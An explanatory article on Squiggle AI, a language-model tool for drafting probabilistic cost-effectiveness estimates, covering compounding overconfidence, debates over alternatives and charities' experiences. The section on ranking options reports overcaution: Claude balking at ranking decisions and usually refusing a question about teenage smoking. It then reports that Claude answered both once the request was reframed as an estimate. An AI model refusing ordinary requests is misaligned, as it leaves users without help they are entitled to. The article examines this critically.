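Each input then has a standard deviation of 0.42 on the log scale, the same as those hours. Multiplying the three inputs adds their logarithms, and the standard deviation of a sum of independent quantities is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. The product's standard deviation on the log scale is therefore √3 × 0.42 = 0.73. Its 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the upper end is e^(3.29 × 0.73), or about 11, times the lower end.

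If the language model was overconfident and each interval should have spanned a factor of 16, the "1 to 4" hours should have been "0.5 to 8", with the same median of 2. Every standard deviation doubles, so the product's interval should span a factor of about 122, but the program still reports 11. The reported interval therefore reaches only 0.82 standard deviations either side of the middle, instead of the intended 1.645. About 59% of a bell curve's area lies within 0.82 standard deviations of the middle, so the stated 90% interval contains the truth only about 59% of the time.

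This case is severe, but not far from the measurements. If Squiggle AI's inputs had the 68% coverage that Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved on news forecasts, and their intervals were wrong only in being too narrow, each interval that spanned a factor of 4 should have spanned a factor of about 10. The product's interval should have spanned a factor of about 53.

Overconfidence also changes the mean, which is the figure people usually quote from a cost-effectiveness model. The product's mean is 1.3 times its median with the narrow inputs and 2.9 times its median with the wide ones. Widening the ranges to correct the overconfidence would lengthen the right tail and more than double the mean without changing any median.

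The inputs considered so far have been too narrow but correctly centred. The product's coverage is then no worse than that of each input, because a high draw on one tends to offset a low draw on another. Errors in the same direction make the product less accurate. If all three true values are 1.6 times the language model's medians, each still lies inside its own interval, which extends to twice the median. But the true product is 4.1 times the estimated median, which puts it outside the product's interval, since that extends only to 3.3 times the median.

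Fortuna and Bertalanič found a sign of this compounding. In one experiment, language models listed the factors in a Fermi problem and software multiplied them, much as Squiggle does. This made the answers worse than when the language models did the whole problem, raising the share off by more than a factor of 100 from 51.5% to 66.9%. Supplying a list of reference values made the error larger still. The researchers concluded that the language models had chosen the wrong factors and that the arithmetic was not at fault. A product of several wrong factors can be further off than one wrong guess.

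The experiment used a pool of five small language models, none of which had a stage like Squiggle AI's "Update Estimates" to catch an absurd total. A larger language model would probably choose better factors. The comparison would be easy to repeat with Squiggle AI by giving it questions with known answers, asking Claude the same questions directly, and checking which comes closer.

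## The arguments over letting a language model draft the estimate

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Squiggle AI with simpler alternatives, so the case for preferring it rests on argument, much of it in the comments under QURI's posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong. Some readers doubted that estimation needed its own tool and language, and others doubted that a language model's numbers were useful in any form.

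### Squiggle or Python

Roman Leventov, commenting on Gooen's announcement, argued that existing Python software could serve the same purpose. He proposed Marimo, a notebook that shows code and interactive results on one page, together with PyMC, a library for probabilistic models. Marimo already had free hosting, sharing, an online editor and an AI assistant. He granted that PyMC might be somewhat more cumbersome for simple estimates, but doubted that this justified maintaining a separate language and web server. He also suspected that PyMC could scale to more complex models than Squiggle.

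The Slack calculation gives an idea of the difference. In PyMC it would look roughly like this:

```
with pm.Model():
    hours = pm.LogNormal("hours", mu=0.693, sigma=0.421)
    pm.Deterministic("return", hours * 40 / 8.75)
    draws = pm.sample_prior_predictive()
```

Here 0.693 and 0.421 are the centre and spread of the logarithm, which somebody has to calculate from "1 to 4". A charity manager who thinks the range should be "0.5 to 8" can easily change the Squiggle version, but probably couldn't change this one. Still, a programmer could write a short Python function that accepts the two endpoints, so the example is a better argument for a convenient notation than for a whole new language. PyMC can also use data to update an estimate, which Squiggle can't, so Leventov's proposal is probably better for a charity with its own records.

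Gooen replied that relying on new projects is risky. Marimo was about a year old, and two people ran it. People had urged QURI to commit to the programming languages Julia and OCaml, and the lead developers of one promising OCaml project had since left. Leventov answered that Marimo had raised $5 million from investors and that its open-source code could outlast the company. Gooen was as hesitant about software that depends on venture capital as about small independent projects. But Squiggle also came from a small team, and QURI stopped developing it about a year and a half after this exchange.

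Gooen also said that Squiggle AI is fairly independent of the Squiggle language, and that QURI could reuse most of the software and lessons with another language and offer Python output if users wanted it. This is plausible, since code in any language needs drafting, repair and review, although the long list of common Squiggle errors would be useless in Python. If the language is replaceable, the main reason to keep it is the interface, which Gooen described as highly optimised for this kind of estimation and easy for QURI to customise.

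Another commenter, nathanhb, thought Squiggle was for people who are comfortable with probability but not with complex code, and suggested that it use Python behind the scenes. Squiggle AI's users don't have to write the code, but they do have to read it, and Squiggle is easier to read than Python. Python is easier for language models to write because they have been trained on far more of it. Using Python would not have corrected the Grand Canyon estimate, where the language model probably confused cement with concrete.

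### Asking Claude directly

A LessWrong user compared Squiggle AI with Claude itself. The user had liked Squiggle when it came out, but had forgotten about it and kept working in Python notebooks. They used Squiggle AI to recreate charts that Claude had made for them in a conversation about risk. They eventually got most of what they wanted, but it was slower and more frustrating than using Claude, which could make interactive charts with sliders. They expected Claude to get better at this within a few months, and called the competition "a tough race to be in".

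Gooen agreed that Claude and ChatGPT are hard to beat at many things. He said Squiggle AI was for a fairly specific purpose, cost-effectiveness models without much functional complexity, and that anyone who wanted elaborate custom diagrams was better off with Claude. The user's trial was about charts, which Gooen had already acknowledged were a weakness, so it gives little evidence about the quality of the estimates.

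One of Gooen's arguments for the tool in the announcement was that ordinary chatbots typically can't run simulations, and that those with access to Python give less interactive results than Squiggle. If Claude could already produce charts with sliders, Squiggle's advantage in interactivity was small even at launch.

Gooen hoped users would eventually not need to know which tool suits which question. Claude might call Squiggle AI whenever a conversation needed a model, or slow tools like Squiggle AI might build large models in advance and publish the results for assistants to look up. Squiggle AI would then no longer compete with Claude for users, but it would still have to improve on what Claude can do with Python alone.

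### Good structure, doubtful numbers

During the contest, Arepo complained that it was hard to get probabilities out of language models, "let alone convincing ones". Gooen answered that they are good at structuring a problem, which is a different skill. He had little reason to defend the numbers, since in his own announcement he warned against trusting them and suggested other tools for estimating individual distributions.

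The user who consulted a roommate relied on Squiggle AI for structure, the skill that Gooen defended, and on the roommate for expertise. Used this way, the tool can help even if all its numbers are poor, because someone who knows the subject will replace them.

The structure of an estimate can be wrong too. Fortuna and Bertalanič's small language models, for example, chose the wrong factors. An expert will spot a bad number more easily than a missing line or a missing link between two lines. A commenter who had worked in northern Nigeria described such links in response to Max Ghenis's *Interactive replication of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model*, a web version of the calculations that the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes. The commenter said that when outreach for a health programme improved, more people used it, fewer dropped out and supplies became steadier, all at the same time.

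A model that treats such inputs as independent will give too narrow a range. Suppose two inputs each have a 90% interval that spans a factor of 4. Their product spans a factor of about 7 if they are independent, but 16 if they rise and fall together. The roommate could approve both inputs and still get the wrong range for the result.

### Ranking options that a language model won't choose between

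Gooen noticed that Claude was sometimes very reluctant to say which of a few decisions seemed best. When he asked it to estimate the impact of each one and rank them, it did so right away. Similarly, in the launch example on taboo activities for teenagers, Claude used Squiggle AI to answer a question about smoking that it usually refuses. Gooen presented the answer, $500 to $2,000 a year in social capital, as reasoning from first principles against social norms.

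The figure of $500 to $2,000 covers only the social benefit of smoking and leaves out the harm to health, so it doesn't show whether a teenager should smoke. It is also far too precise an estimate of that benefit. If the program states it as "500 to 2000", Squiggle gives a 5% chance that the benefit is below $500 and no chance that it is negative, as it would be if a teenager lost friends by smoking. The range spans a factor of 4, which implies that the social value of smoking is as easy to guess as the hours a chat archive saves. In another launch example, Squiggle AI estimated that a 30-year-old man would gain $1,000 to $100,000 from the HPV vaccine. That range spans a factor of 100, though the vaccine is far better studied. A final result should have a wider range than a single input, but the contrast suggests that the width of a range depends little on how much is known about the subject.

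A ranking requires less knowledge than a dollar figure. One launch example compared five ways to help animals and ranked legislative change first and genetic modification second. If the language model had overvalued animal welfare by the same factor throughout, the order would not change. Errors that affect only one option, such as a wrong estimate of the odds of passing a law, can change it. Suppose that each option's own error is independent and typically sixfold, as in Sentinel's test of Fermi questions, and follows a bell curve on the log scale. With nothing else to go on, an option with an estimated tenfold lead would actually be better about 73% of the time.

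Claude's willingness to rank options would count as candour if it had a settled view that it otherwise withheld. Repeating the request with the options reworded and reordered would test this. A settled view should produce the same ranking each time, although the ranking could still be wrong, since language models repeat many of their errors. Gooen reports no such test, and the very different results he saw between runs of Squiggle AI count against a settled view. Asking for estimates more likely turns a request for advice, which Claude treats with caution, into a calculation that needs inputs. The user at least gets assumptions to criticise, which a refusal doesn't provide, but Claude's readiness to supply inputs is no evidence that they are accurate.

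### What charities found in 2025 and 2026

Other organisations have since used general-purpose language models for cost-effectiveness work and described the results on the EA Forum. In a reply to *Is AI making charities more productive*, the head of the impact team at ProVeg International estimated that Claude had saved close to a week in building a model to forecast how one country office's three-year plan would affect greenhouse gas emissions. The reply supports Gooen's report of time saved, but it does not show that the forecast was accurate.

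A charity incubation programme gave a more detailed favourable account. Its trainees set the budgets and key assumptions, and Claude did the calculations step by step while staff reviewed every cell. An outside reader found the animal welfare models very thorough. A team member had dreaded building the models more than any other part of the programme and was glad of the help. However, the review took more time than any other part of the modelling, and the team member was confident that some mistakes remained. People supplied most of the judgement in this case, whereas Squiggle AI guesses every input the user leaves out.

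GiveWell's experience is the strongest evidence on the other side, though it used AI to criticise its research, not to draft estimates. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how one AI summarised the literature on a programme, then a second came up with 20 to 30 possible criticisms and selected the best 15. In a January 2026 forum post, GiveWell reported that about 85% of the criticisms were irrelevant or rested on misunderstandings. That leaves about two useful criticisms per programme, which researchers found by reviewing the output for around 75 minutes. GiveWell guessed that newer language models had raised the useful share to roughly 30%.

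Some of the useful criticisms could change the structure of an estimate, such as the possibility that people treated for syphilis catch it again from untreated partners. The AI was worse at estimating how much a problem mattered. It often wrote that one "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%" without a solid basis. GiveWell thought this was most likely because the AI couldn't work with models spread over several spreadsheets. This fits Gooen's view that language models are better at suggesting what to consider than at putting a number on it, though most of the suggestions were poor too.

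In *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* (2026), a developer named Todd blamed GiveWell's method instead of the language model. He described a six-stage system with separate agents to investigate, check sources and calculate. One agent ran code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to tie each claimed effect to a particular input. Of 31 criticisms of a water chlorination programme, 28 survived, at a total cost of about $30.

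Todd acknowledged that his filters might be too permissive. His success rate of about 90% is not comparable with GiveWell's 15%, because his own AI agents decided what passed, while GiveWell relied on its researchers' judgment. A commenter also asked whether the gain came from using Claude instead of GPT. Squiggle AI already has the advantage Todd wanted, since every number in a Squiggle model belongs to a line of code. Users can therefore see how much the result changes when they change an input, but they still have to decide what the input should be.

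Ghenis found the same limit when he rebuilt GiveWell's models for six charities. He matched 46 of the 51 results to within 0.001%, but wrote that "the arithmetic was never the hard part". The inputs came from years of site visits, literature reviews and internal debate. His first version used the wrong malaria death rate and understated the value of bed nets roughly twofold in some countries. He could catch such errors by comparing his results with GiveWell's, but someone who asks Squiggle AI a new question has no finished answer to compare with.

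### Quick to write, slow to read

People who build a model by hand understand it by the time they finish. Gooen pointed out that this no longer holds when an AI writes the model in minutes, so the user has to learn its inputs, assumptions and outputs quickly. He admitted that QURI had not solved this problem, despite its work on its editor and Style Guide. Many readers don't know programming, and results can depend heavily on exact definitions. For instance, readers of ALLFED's second pandemic model have to look closely to notice that it counts lives saved, although the team had asked about the collapse of civilisation.

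GiveWell has kept its models in spreadsheets for transparency and simplicity, but Brendan Phillips of GiveWell wrote that a way to convert them to code for language models would be valuable. Squiggle is a compromise between spreadsheets and code, since a language model can write it and most people can read its ranges.

Readable code still doesn't show where a number came from. Gooen later built a wiki on longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves great weight, and had language models write all of it. He warned readers that a percentage without a citation "might well be a guess by Claude". A line of Squiggle such as "25 to 64" calls for the same caution, because it looks identical whether it comes from payroll records or the language model. If each line had a note giving its source, readers would know which numbers to check first.

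### QURI's move to maintenance mode

Gooen announced on 19 June 2026 that QURI was moving into maintenance mode after about seven years. He had felt constrained by the funding for computing and had become more concerned that very powerful AI might arrive soon. He decided he would do more good by taking a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind than by continuing QURI. None of these reasons is a judgement on Squiggle AI.

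QURI now has no full-time employees, though Gooen remains president of its board and a couple of part-time contractors continue. Squiggle Hub and Guesstimate will keep running, as will RoastMyPost, a newer tool that uses language models to evaluate blog posts. QURI has enough committed funding for at least four years of basic maintenance. It is shutting down two older forecasting projects, Foretold and Metaforecast, which had already stopped working.

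In the comments, a reader asked why Squiggle and Guesstimate had not become a business. Gooen answered that the market was small and that he was more motivated to help altruistic researchers than corporate customers. He thought Squiggle had many strengths but wasn't sure they were enough to support a large company, especially as stronger language models were "changing the trade-offs around decision tools". Better language models make it easier to manage without a dedicated tool, as the LessWrong user expected, though they would also write better Squiggle code.

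QURI will still review outside contributions when it can, and Gooen invited anyone who wants to improve the tools to get in touch. Squiggle AI's code is public, so a volunteer could build the Python version that Leventov wanted.
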